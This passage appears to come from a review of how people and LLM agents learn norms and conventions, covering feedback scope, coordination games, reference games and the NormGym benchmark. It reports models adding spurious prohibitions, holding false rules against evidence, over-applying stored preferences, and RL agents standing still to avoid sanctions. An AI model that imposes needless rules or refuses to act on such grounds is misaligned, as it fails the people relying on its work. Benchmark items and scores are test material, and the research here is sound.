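| Another letter to Mrs Lind | "Mrs Lind" | "Mrs Lind" | "Mrs Lind" |
| A text message to Mrs Lind | "Margaret" | "Mrs Lind" | "Mrs Lind" |
| A letter to a client who signs as "Tom" | "Tom" | "Tom" | "Mr Reed" |
| A contract that needs her full name | "Margaret Lind" | "Margaret Lind" | "Mrs Lind" |

The manager cannot tell from the next letter to Mrs Lind which reading the agent has adopted. If the agent assumes that speakers rarely mean something more general than they say, it can rule out the overly broad reading, but that doesn't help it with the text message. Knowing the manager's reason would help. If Mrs Lind finds first names too familiar, they are probably wrong in text messages too. If the home's lawyers asked for formality during a dispute with her, the rule might lapse when the dispute ends.

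People's own norms give some guidance about how widely a norm applies. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, asked 80 people to list what one is supposed to do (prescriptions) or not allowed to do (prohibitions) in eight settings, such as a beach and a restaurant. Of the 80 most frequently listed prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one setting, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. This suggests that prohibitions carry over to new settings more often than prescriptions do. But the lists record what came to mind. When the researchers asked directly, people said that prescriptions from other settings applied about half the time.

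### How LLMs apply a correction

An LLM can follow a rule as soon as the rule is in its input, but it may also apply the rule where it doesn't belong. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 100 pieces of feedback, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." It tested each one on prompts where it applied, similar prompts where it didn't, and unrelated prompts. For example, feedback asking for only code in answers to Python questions should not change the answer to a question about C++ libraries.

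They compared the answers of Mistral-7B, a small model, before and after it received the feedback. In the table, 1 is the largest possible change. A good method scores high where the feedback applies and close to 0 where it does not.

| Method | Change where feedback applies | Change where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, and the model first reasons about its relevance | 0.40 | 0.25 |
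| Training only on cases where feedback applies | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompt told the model to use the feedback only where it was relevant, and this did not prevent large changes elsewhere. C3PO, the researchers' own method, trains the model on examples of both kinds. GPT-4, a larger model, reads the feedback and writes prompts where it should apply, along with near misses. Unrelated prompts come from an existing collection. Mistral answers all of them, then revises its answers to the first group in line with the feedback. Training minimises

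$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{applies}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near misses})$$

The DPO term makes the revised answers more probable relative to the originals. The SFT terms, weighted by the λs, make the model reproduce its original answers where the feedback doesn't apply. The user supplies one sentence, but training uses 960 near misses and 960 unrelated prompts for each piece of feedback. GPT-4 in effect supplies the prior, so if it gets the feedback's scope wrong, Mistral will learn the mistake.

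*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model directly on answers paired with the comments they received. The usual method reduces each comment to a score, which would lose a qualifier such as "with this client".

Newer and larger models also apply preferences too widely. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models stored profiles of invented users, each with five preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote formal messages, for example to a tax official or a bank. Three annotators had agreed which preferences suited each message. The table shows how often four of the models applied preferences, before and after the researchers told them to be selective.

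| Model | Unsuitable preferences: before | After | Suitable preferences: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |

Nicknames and emojis were among the hardest preferences for the models to leave out. In one message, a model introduced its user to an insurance agent as "Rambo". Yoon and colleagues conclude that telling models to be selective is not a complete solution. But Gemini's improvement suggests that it could already judge most of these cases and was treating stored preferences as orders. The test used models from late 2025, so newer ones may do better. It also excluded cases on which the annotators disagreed, where people would most need to explain when a preference applies.

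Researchers call this fault over-personalisation. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for it in assistants with memory. According to *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), *OP-Bench* also counts needless repetition and flattery.

Models can also read a preference too narrowly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that LLMs did worse on new cases that shared the reason behind a preference than on the original cases. An agent with this weakness might write "Dear Mrs Lind" but still sign off with "Cheers!" A model could have both faults if it matches the wording of a correction and ignores its purpose.

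A system that applies a correction too broadly can start getting questions wrong that it previously got right. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns experts' corrections into reusable rules. With simulated corrections to 299 answers, its score on 1,201 other questions rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. But on 17 questions about one class of drugs, the system reused a rule from a neighbouring topic, and its score fell from 100% to 5.9%.

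To try to prevent such mistakes, the system in *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) records what the user wants, where it applies and any exceptions. It then writes examples in which the rule is followed, broken or irrelevant. A separate LLM call labels these examples without seeing the intended labels, and the system activates an automatic check only if the labels match the intended ones. If the meaning of a correction remains unclear, the system does not use it.

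The automatic checks matter because models often fail to follow a rule even when it is in their input. In a preliminary test on 19 coding tasks, six models satisfied an average of 31.6% of a single user's preferences without any rules, 55.0% with all the rules in their input, and 70.1% with scoped rules and checks.

In the main experiments, simulated users corrected the agents during some tasks and then stayed silent during new ones. On ClawArena, a test of agents on long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in 39.2% of rounds with TellOnce and in 81.5% with the best competing memory system. However, Zhou and colleagues count only violations of preferences that apply. An agent that stopped using any client's first name would commit no violation in its letters to Mrs Lind. Addressing Tom as "Mr Reed" would count as a violation only if the user had also asked for first names with him.

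## Adopting the conventions of a partner or group

A newcomer can discover some mistakes without anyone correcting them. Suppose the new care worker pushes a trolley along a narrow corridor and keeps to her left, while a colleague coming the other way keeps to his right. They meet head-on and have to stop. Either rule would work if everyone followed it, so the home relies on a convention.

Game theorists call this a coordination game. Everyone wants to match, and several ways of matching are equally good. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. A learner can't work out which one a group uses by asking which is best. But partners have no reason to break the convention in secret, and a mistake causes a visible failure of coordination even if nobody shows disapproval.

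### What one observation can settle

If the worker thinks the two corridor rules are equally likely, and people always follow the one in use, then watching one colleague is enough to identify it. If people follow the rule only 90% of the time, seeing one person keep left raises her belief in that rule from 0.5 to 0.9, and seeing a second person do so raises it to about 0.99. A near collision is just as informative, because ruling out one side leaves only the other. With ten options, a failure would rule out only one, unless she also saw what her partner did.

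Now suppose the home has ten conventions with two options each, which makes 1,024 possible combinations. If the conventions are independent, she learns nothing about the other nine from observing one, so she needs ten observations. She can learn faster if they are correlated. Suppose two companies with opposite habits run all the local homes, and each home follows its company on each convention with probability 0.9. Observing one convention then raises her chance of correctly guessing each of the other nine from 50% to 82%.

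### Self-play with a few observations

Before LLM agents became common, researchers tried to build this ability into agents that learn in simulation. In self-play, agents practise together until they reach an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own strategy. This works for a two-player game such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a strategy from any equilibrium is safe against every opponent. Self-play can fail in coordination games. For example, cars that practise together may all learn to drive on the left and then enter a country where people drive on the right.

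Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, gave the agents a small set of observations, D, from the group they would join. Each observation pairs a situation s with the action a that a member took in it. During practice, agent i tries to maximise

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}_i] + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

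where π_i(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and D_i contains the observations that apply to its role. The first term rewards playing well with the other learners, and the second rewards acting as the group does. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments.

A few observations can be enough because they only have to tip practice towards one equilibrium, and practice then settles the cases that were not observed. If an agent starts with a random preference for left or right at each of five corners, and practice always ends with whichever side was more common at the start, the agent has an even chance of learning to keep left. If observations fix one corner as left, the chance rises to 69%. It rises to 88% with two corners and 100% with three.

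An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that observations never shrink the basin of the group's convention, and that some observations enlarge it. The proof covers games in which each player's move towards a convention makes it more attractive to the others, and assumes that the observations only set the starting point. Constant pressure to match the observations could create false solutions. For example, if five people earn a point for each person they match and one of them must always choose A, then one A and four Bs becomes stable. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept the pressure constant in their experiments anyway and saw no sign of this problem.

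| Game | Possible conventions | Self-play alone | Self-play with observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drivers on a grid | Keep left or keep right | Learns either | Learns the group's side from 20 observations |
| A speaker guides a listener to one of three landmarks | At least 6,840 codes | Agents trained separately cannot communicate | Communicates well after relatively few observations |
| Two hunters on a grid | Hunt a stag together or gather plants alone | Always gathers plants | Often hunts after a moderate number of observations |

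In the traffic game, there were 20 observations, two per driver, and imitating them without self-play did not produce a good driver. In the second game, the speaker has 20 symbols for three landmarks, which gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. A newcomer who knows the symbol for the red landmark can infer almost nothing about the symbol for the blue one. In the hunting game, going for stags is a better convention than going for plants, since a shared stag gives each hunter a reward of 5 and a plant gives 1. But a hunter who goes for a stag alone gets nothing, so learners give up on stags before they become good at catching them together. Learners that observed hunters got past this stage.

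The agents in the traffic game had only twenty observations, but after receiving them they also practised for 800,000 episodes. They would have to train again if they joined a group that drove on the other side. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that in simple games an agent could list every equilibrium and pick the one that best fits the observations. Self-play found only two conventions in the traffic game, so an agent that had saved a strategy for each could choose between them after one clear observation.

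The method also assumes that the group's behaviour is an equilibrium of the simulated game. If sanctions alone sustain a norm and the simulation omits them, practice will lead the agent away from the norm.

Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, also gave their agents many of the group's actions without the situations that prompted them. This evidence is easier to collect. A French driver in England, for example, can see that cars stay on the left without knowing what each driver was looking at or trying to do. A second network, the adversary, learns to tell the group's actions from the agent's, and the agent learns to fool it.

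Knowing how often a group uses each action can rule out many of its possible strategies. With four situations and two actions, there are 16 strategies. If the newcomer knows that the group uses each action in half of the situations, six remain. If the group always uses the same action, only one remains, so the French driver needs no other information. In a code, however, a newcomer who sees only the actions learns which signals people use but not what they mean.

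The experiments fit this account. In one, a speaker guided a partner to a target with messages made up of 128 numbers. The agents saw 4,096 of the group's messages without their situations, plus zero to six complete examples, which paired a message with its situation. With zero or one complete example, the adversary could not work out what the messages meant. With two to four, the new method did significantly better than the 2019 one. Across three tasks, it sometimes matched other methods that had twice as many complete examples. The method can backfire when the sample is small, because an adversary that has seen only one action will push the agent to repeat it everywhere.

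### Names that two people share

Both methods train a new agent for each group, whereas people adapt to a partner within minutes. Psychologists study this adaptation with repeated reference games, in which a speaker describes one of several pictures and a listener has to pick it out. The same pictures come up repeatedly, and they are often tangrams, which are abstract shapes with no standard names.

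*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a speaker who first calls something "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, may call it just "martini". People who missed the start of the conversation often can't understand the short names.

The theory that Hawkins and colleagues build on treats this as a trade-off between being understood and saving effort. A speaker prefers the description with the highest utility,

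$$U = (1-w)\log p - w\,c$$

where p is the probability that the listener picks the right picture, c is the cost of the description, and w is the weight the speaker gives to saving effort. Suppose w is 0.1, each word costs 1, and a stranger would understand the eight-word description with probability 0.95 but "martini" with only 0.2. The utilities are −0.85 and −1.55, so the speaker uses the long version. Once the partner would understand "martini" with probability 0.9, its utility is −0.19 and the speaker switches. The break-even probability is about 0.44.

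Speakers do not assume that a new partner will know the name they settled on with an earlier one. In a 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds, and speakers went back to long descriptions before shortening them again. Fay and colleagues later studied communities of eight people who communicated by drawing instead of talking. People started afresh with their first few new partners, but with later ones they began to use their established drawings from the start. The study included only four communities, so this pattern needs more evidence.

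Hawkins and colleagues explain both results with a hierarchical Bayesian model. In the model, a speaker has separate beliefs about what each partner takes a word to mean, and more general beliefs about the community, which serve as the prior when the speaker meets a stranger. Beliefs about a partner change quickly, and evidence from different partners gradually changes the beliefs about the community.

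As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the speaker's prior is equivalent to having met five partners, one of whom understood "martini". Each new partner who accepts the name counts as one more who understood it, no matter how many times the name succeeds with that partner. The estimated chance that the next stranger will understand rises from 0.20 to 0.33 after one partner, 0.43 after two and 0.50 after three. If the break-even point is 0.44, the speaker first tries "martini" on a stranger after three partners have accepted it.

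Where a name comes from also affects who else knows it. If the care worker and a colleague coin "the aquarium" for the glass-walled office, nobody else has heard the name, but if the colleague was already using it before the care worker arrived, other staff probably use it too. Some researchers reserve "convention" for names that a whole community shares and call an agreement between two partners a "conceptual pact".

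*Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) reports that pacts can also extend to pictures the pair has not discussed. This suggests that names, like the habits of the two care companies, are not fully independent of one another.

### LLMs as speakers and listeners

An LLM with the whole conversation in its input has the information it needs to learn the names its partner uses for things. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested whether five models that accept images would use that information. Each game had four similar images, and each image came up six times.

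As speakers, the models did not become more efficient without being told to. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on. When told to shorten their messages, they did, but they kept introducing new words, which makes a listener work harder. They shortened their messages and settled on stable names only when the instructions explicitly asked for both.

The models did better as listeners, a role closer to a newcomer's position, in which they read descriptions from recorded games between two people. When GPT-4's input left out the earlier rounds, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8% as the descriptions became shorter. When the input included the earlier rounds and showed the images only once, GPT-4 and Claude eventually reached 100%. That result may overstate their ability, because each image kept its label and a model could match a phrase to a label without looking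 at the picture. When the images changed places every time, GPT-4 improved only from 88.9% to 91.2%.

Later tests of newer models have given conflicting results. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs match pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds. A director described the baskets and a matcher put them in order, and both could ask questions.

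| Director | Matcher | Average change in accuracy per round (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | +4.0 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | −15.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | −5.3 |

Pairs of people raised their scores from 80% to over 90%. GPT-5.2 directors began well but later added needless new words or described the baskets in the wrong order. However, the model ran with reasoning off and could not look back at pictures from earlier rounds. With reasoning on, pairs of GPT-5.2 finished with scores of 92% to 100%, though with only one or two runs per setting.

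*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports that human pairs and GPT-5 pairs both improved at a tangram game, but mixed pairs did poorly. GPT-5 received the same instructions as people, plus a required answer format. *TRACE* (2026) describes a less favourable result from Zhao and Conwell, who tested five models on tangrams in 2025. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but pairs of models showed no comparable pattern.

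Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, traced part of the disagreement to the instructions. Pairs of GPT-5.5 told to be "informative but concise" averaged 710 words per round, with little shortening. Forceful instructions to use fewer words cut this by 76%. Under these instructions, the names for all 12 baskets shrank from a combined 59 words to 33 over five rounds, and final accuracy was 97.5%. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the demand for brevity may not explain the whole gap.

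A model that repeats a full description uses more words than it needs, but its partner can still understand it. When the model is new to a group, it matters more whether it adopts names that others propose. The same paper cites a puzzle experiment in which people adopted GPT-4.1's names more often than it adopted theirs. A care robot with this tendency might understand "the aquarium" but keep saying "the glass-walled office on the ground floor" until the staff used that phrase too.

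Agreement between two copies of one model is also weak evidence of learning, because the copies may choose the same name without any shared history. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) checks for this by comparing real pairs with artificial pairs whose members had the same tasks but had not interacted. The models' wording was similar but not specific to their partners.

Models that don't shorten repeated references on their own can be trained to do so. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took examples from 2,000 television scripts in which a character mentions something at length and later refers to it briefly. Models trained to prefer the brief form for later mentions shortened their messages by up to 26% in a word game they had not been trained on. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*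 (2025) reports that a model trained on simulated games shortened its messages by 41% with human listeners, who also became 16% more successful over the course of a game.

### Forming a convention and joining one

Partners in a reference game have to create names together, whereas a newcomer to a settled group only has to find out what the others already do. A rule that suits one task may fail at the other. An agent that always copies its partner after a mismatch will fit into a settled group after one mistake. But if two such agents meet and one says Q while the other says M, both will switch, fail again and keep swapping.

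*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studthe formation of conventions among LLMs. In its version of the name game, agents pick letters from a list, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent remembers its last five plays, and its prompt does not mention that it belongs to a larger group.

Populations of 24 agents, choosing among ten letters, agreed on one letter by population round 15 with three of the four models tested. Llama-2, the oldest model, took longer. The paper does not define a population round, but if each agent plays about once per round, each had played roughly 15 times by then. Human groups in the name game took about 30 rounds, though they could type any name they liked. Populations of 200 LLM agents reached agreement at a similar speed to the smaller ones.

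The experiment's data on single choices give some idea of how a newcomer would adapt to a settled group, although the experiment did not test this. When the letters were Q and M, a Llama-3.1 agent switched after one mismatch 97.3% of the time and kept its letter after one match 99.4% of the time. The published probabilities imply that, on its second play, a newcomer would match a group that always chooses M about 97% of the time and a group that always chooses Q more than 99% of the time. This is close to perfect one-shot adoption, in a game where the agent sees its partner's choice and has only one alternative.

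The agents avoid endless swapping because they become less predictable after two mismatches. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose M 55% of the time. After the same mismatches in the opposite order, it chose M 85% of the time. First choices were evenly split, but all 40 populations of Llama-3.1 agents settled on M. When Ashery and colleagues started a population with every agent using Q, it drifted to M without outside pressure. A newcomer could therefore learn Q correctly and soon help to replace it.

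The experiment also included planted agents that always used the other letter. One planted agent among 48 overturned the weaker convention in a Llama-3 population, but overturning the stronger convention in a Llama-2 population took 16 out of 24. The tipping point for human groups was about a quarter of the group. Adapting after little evidence helps an LLM join a group, but it may also let one persistent outsider change the whole group's convention.

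## Learning an unfamiliar community's norms from behaviour and sanctions

A newcomer to a community with an arbitrary norm may not even know whether the norm concerns doors, seats or queues, whereas an agent in the two-letter name game knows what the convention is about and has only one alternative to try. Li and colleagues built NormGym to put LLM agents in the newcomer's position. The agents must infer a hidden norm from other agents' behaviour and public sanctions, and the norms are odd enough that they are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data.

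### A café with a hidden norm

In NormGym, six to ten agents move around a grid that represents a café, a library or one of eight other public places. The model under test controls one agent, the newcomer, and simple planning programs control the rest. Each agent wears an orange, green or blue shirt that shows its social group. Each agent also has a two-part task, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and at every step it moves one square or waits.

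One norm applies to everyone for the whole episode. An agent can physically break it, but a red cross then appears on that agent for one step, where all the others can see it. The newcomer's reward on each step is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - 20\,\omega$$

where ω is 1 if the newcomer has just broken the norm and 0 if it has not. R_task includes 10 points for completing each part of the task, minus 0.1 for every step and 5 for causing a collision. A single breach cancels the reward for the whole task, so a forbidden short cut never pays.

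Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms in four families.

| Family | Norms | What they restrict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where agents may go | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when an agent may act | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | How agents queue | The queue goes one square left, then straight back from the counter |
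| Allocation | 11 | Who may use a shared space, seat or door | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right |

The norms within a family are close variants of each other. The bent queue, for example, has four versions, so a newcomer who notices only that the queue bends will often stand in the wrong place.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step, the model receives a picture of the scene and a text description, then replies with its reasoning, next action, best guess at the norm and confidence in that guess. One of the other agents is a rule-breaker, which has no information about the norm and always takes the shortest route. When other agents finish their tasks, they leave and new ones replace them, but the newcomer starts a new task with its memory intact.

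The model then uses its last guess in six test episodes and cannot revise it. Three take place in the café and three in a layout it has not seen, with new starting positions and goals. Li and colleagues arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer completes both parts of its task and never breaks the norm. An agent that stands still may never break the norm, but it fails because it does not complete the task.

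### From the first red cross to the test

The norm against leaving through the bottom door shows what a good learner could learn from a few observations. Suppose the newcomer sees an orange agent leave through the bottom door and get a red cross. Nine of the 50 norms concern doors, and five of those would forbid this exit: the two that require everyone to leave by the left door or by the right door, the one that bans the bottom door, and two of the three that assign a door to each group.

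A green agent then leaves by the left door without a cross. This rules out the norms that everyone must leave by the right door and that green agents must leave by the bottom door. Next, a blue agent leaves by the right door without a cross, which rules out everything except the ban on the bottom door. The newcomer has now identified the norm from one sanction and two compliant exits, without breaking any norm itself.

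The models' task is harder than this because they don't receive the list of nine. A cross on an agent at a door could also refer to the turn on which the agent moved or the route it took.

In the café test for this norm, the newcomer has to sit at the bottom right and then leave by any door it chooses. The bottom door is the closest, but a newcomer that has learned the norm walks to one of the others. A newcomer that wrongly believes everyone must leave by the left door also avoids the bottom door, so it gets a joint success too. The score therefore measures whether the newcomer's guess leads to acceptable behaviour, which is slightly easier than guessing the norm correctly.

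### How well the models did

The table gives joint success in per cent, first in the café, then in new layouts. Li and colleagues trained two reinforcement learners, and the table shows the better one.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 / 69.4 | 48.5 / 54.5 | 66.7 / 54.2 | 30.3 / 24.2 | 55.3 / 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 / 44.4 | 45.5 / 57.6 | 20.8 / 29.2 | 48.5 / 36.4 | 44.0 / 40.7 |
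| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 / 36.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 37.5 / 14.6 | 15.2 / 15.2 | 24.0 / 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learner | 44.4 / 8.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.1 / 0.0 | 12.7 / 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100 / 100 | 84.8 / 84.8 | 91.7 / 83.4 | 84.8 / 87.8 | 90.7 / 88.7 |
| Best human result per norm (25 norms) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 80 | 88 / 100 | 67 / 67 | 88 / 88 |

Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. Weaker models also got in the way, lengthening the other agents' routes and lowering their rewards.

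GPT-5.6 Sol failed 84 of 150 café tests when it had to learn the norm, but only 14 when Li and colleagues stated the norm and kept the tests otherwise the same. Stating the norm removed five-sixths of the failures, so most of this model's difficulty lies in learning the norm rather than in finding its way or obeying a rule it knows. Li and colleagues ran this comparison only with GPT-5.6 Sol, so Opus 5 might differ.

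The largest gap was for queues, where telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its score from 20.8% to 91.7%. Gemini failed completely on procedure norms. These often depend on timing, and a single picture can show an agent at a door but not that it has moved in two consecutive turns.

The stronger models mostly applied what they learned in the café to new places. A guess stated in words, such as "don't use the bottom door", can be used wherever there is a bottom door. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score for access norms fell from 25 of 36 episodes to 16, perhaps because some of its guesses described particular squares in the café.

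These percentages are less precise than 150 episodes would suggest. Each model went through the learning phase once per norm, so its café score is based on only 50 guesses. Opus 5's 11-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could partly be luck, and each family score is based on just 11 to 16 guesses.

The winning guesses also included extra rules. Opus 5 often listed four or more rules, and 43% of all its rules were spurious, meaning the true norm neither stated nor implied them. Another 29% repeated the instructions. It described one of the bent queues correctly but added a compulsory route to the exit and several areas to avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer rules, of which 34% were right or partly right. Opus 5 could still score higher because obeying many false rules does little harm. The same was true of the extra prohibitions that Oldenburg and Tan's simulated agents accepted.

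### Learning from one's own breaches and from other people

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate every guess from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off well below a perfect score, even though the agents kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions.

The newcomer's guesses improved most after it broke the norm itself, less after it saw another agent get a cross, and hardly at all after it saw agents comply. Most human participants said they learned from watching others, or equally from watching and from their own mistakes.

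(The ratings seem reasonable, but the check on them was weak. Thirty people looked at 300 of the ratings and agreed with about 70%, after seeing the model's score and its explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol was also rating its own guesses along with everyone else's.)

A care robot that learned rules mainly by breaking them would have to annoy the residents about once per rule, the kind of minimum burden that Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell describe.

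In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. It held this belief from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 such moves without getting a cross. The model gave up the belief only when it got a cross itself.

Sanctions in NormGym are automatic, so one of those unpunished moves should have been enough to reject the supposed norm. Even a learner that expected to miss nine crosses out of ten should have rejected it after all 173, because each unpunished move would multiply the norm's odds by 0.9, and together they would divide the odds by about 80 million.

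False prohibitions are especially hard to correct from one's own experience. An agent that wrongly believes it must keep its distance will never find out that it could have come closer. It can learn this safely only by watching someone else. It could also break the supposed rule on purpose, but it would lose 20 points if the rule were real.

People have similar difficulty testing their own guesses. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes a 1960 study by Peter Wason, in which people proposed sets of three numbers to discover a hidden rule. Only 6 of 29 announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Those who more often tried sets that contradicted their current guess tended to find the rule sooner.

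LLM agents can also disregard new observations. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases in which trained agents in a simulated household did this. The agents formed a strong but wrong belief as soon as they had acted, and seeing the actual result shifted it only slightly. The researchers selected cases where this failure had occurred, so the study doesn't show how common it is.

Part of the asymmetry in NormGym may come from the way the test presents the evidence. In the prompts that Li and colleagues published, a sentence tells the model when the newcomer has received a cross. The model's memory covers its last ten steps, plus up to five earlier ones on which it was punished. Another agent's cross appears only as a mark in the picture for one step. The memory lists where the other agents were but not which of them got a cross, so that information survives only if the model happened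 to mention it in its reasoning. (The main text of the paper describes a fuller text input that includes everyone's sanctions, so the published prompts may be incomplete.)

Some asymmetry would also be right because, as the canteen example showed, a learner's own breach followed by a reprimand is strong evidence, while one person's compliance is often weak evidence. Comparing the model with a Bayesian learner that received the same observations would show how much of the asymmetry is a mistake. Even so, the 173 moves were decisive evidence, and the model could see some of them at almost every step.

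### When nobody mentions a norm

NormGym's prompt also helps the model a good deal by explaining what a red cross means and stating that the goal is to infer the group's norm. A new care worker, by contrast, may not realise that there is anything to infer.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice familiar norms when nobody mentions them. The models planned actions in 550 simulated scenes, such as crossing a road or fetching something that belongs to someone else, and could reach each goal politely or rudely. The table shows averages for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro.

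| What the model was told | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about norms | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| The general kind of norm, such as traffic rules | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The exact rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials when they were told nothing about norms, so they usually understood the task. They also presumably knew that people wait their turn in a queue. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a list of general norms that looked relevant, its compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A description of the important objects and people in the scene raised compliance to 67.1%. This suggests that the model had trouble connecting what it saw with what it knew. However, a person wrote the descriptions, and the choice of which objects to describe was a strong hint.

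Stating the rule helped less than it did in NormGym. When given the exact rule, the planners more often sacrificed either the norm or the goal for the other. A robot that learns a norm perfectly may still apply it badly while pursuing a goal.

*NormAct* gives models no sanctions and no unfamiliar norms to learn. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) comes closer to the problem a newcomer faces by testing whether models can learn a group chat's norm from precedent alone. In one example, a group of friends responds to bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. The model reads the conversation and writes the next message. The researchers discarded scenarios in which a model gave the right kind of reply without seeing any precedents.

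When prompted only for the next message, eight models followed the norm in 33.2% of scenarios on average. When also told that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant, they followed it in 46.1% on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 47.4 percentage points to 84.2%, and Claude Fable 5 by 34.2 points to 81.6%. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

These results suggest that LLMs can learn from compliant behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in most of the chats, although it scored only 24.0% in NormGym. Differences between the tasks could explain this gap. In the chats, the whole conversation stays in the model's input, the evidence is text, and the norms are ones a group of friends might plausibly have. The chat score is also uncertain, because there were only 38 scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the answers, including its own. A related Gemini model had done the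 screening, which probably lowered Gemini's starting score and made its improvement look larger.

### Can training help?

In NormGym, Li and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement learning network on each norm for a million steps in the café, 5,000 times as many as the LLM agents had. The networks used DQN, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action.

When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for collisions and breaches, the two versions of the network completed 100.0% and 98.3% of their tasks in the café, but usually broke the norm. With the penalties, task completion fell to 10.7% and 16.0%, and joint success rose only slightly, to 8.0% and 12.7%. The networks waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing else. They had apparently learned that moving leads to punishment, but not which moves caused it.

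Extra rewards for moving towards the goal got the networks moving again but did not reliably improve compliance. Other reinforcement learning methods, or much longer training, might do better. The agents that learned food taboos from punishment trained for hundreds of millions of steps.

Li and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model with about 4 billion weights, to learn new norms. They used 33 norms for training and the other 17 for testing, and trained a separate copy of the model for each family of norms. For example, a copy trained on some queue shapes had to learn new ones in the test.

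For each practice question, the model wrote four answers. Training reinforced each one according to how far its reward exceeded the average of the other three. The table shows how four kinds of practice affected the model's accuracy on the practice task and its joint success in the full test, which was 0.0% before training.

| Practice task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Joint success on new norms |
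|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a good permitted action | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Both choose actions and judge moves | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model learned all the practice tasks but could barely apply what it learned in a full episode. Its best success rate was 13.7%, or seven of 51 test episodes. Because the model uses the same guess in all three tests of a norm, those seven successes could come from as few as three norms. After training, the model still hardly revised its guesses when it saw other agents comply or receive a sanction.

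Training may still be able to fix this. None of the practice tasks rewarded the model for revising its written guess as evidence came in, which is the step that was going wrong. Each practice question also covered only a single moment from an episode, so the model never practised learning over a whole episode. Li and colleagues note that their base model was small, and a larger one might benefit more from the same practice.

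### How hard is the test for people?

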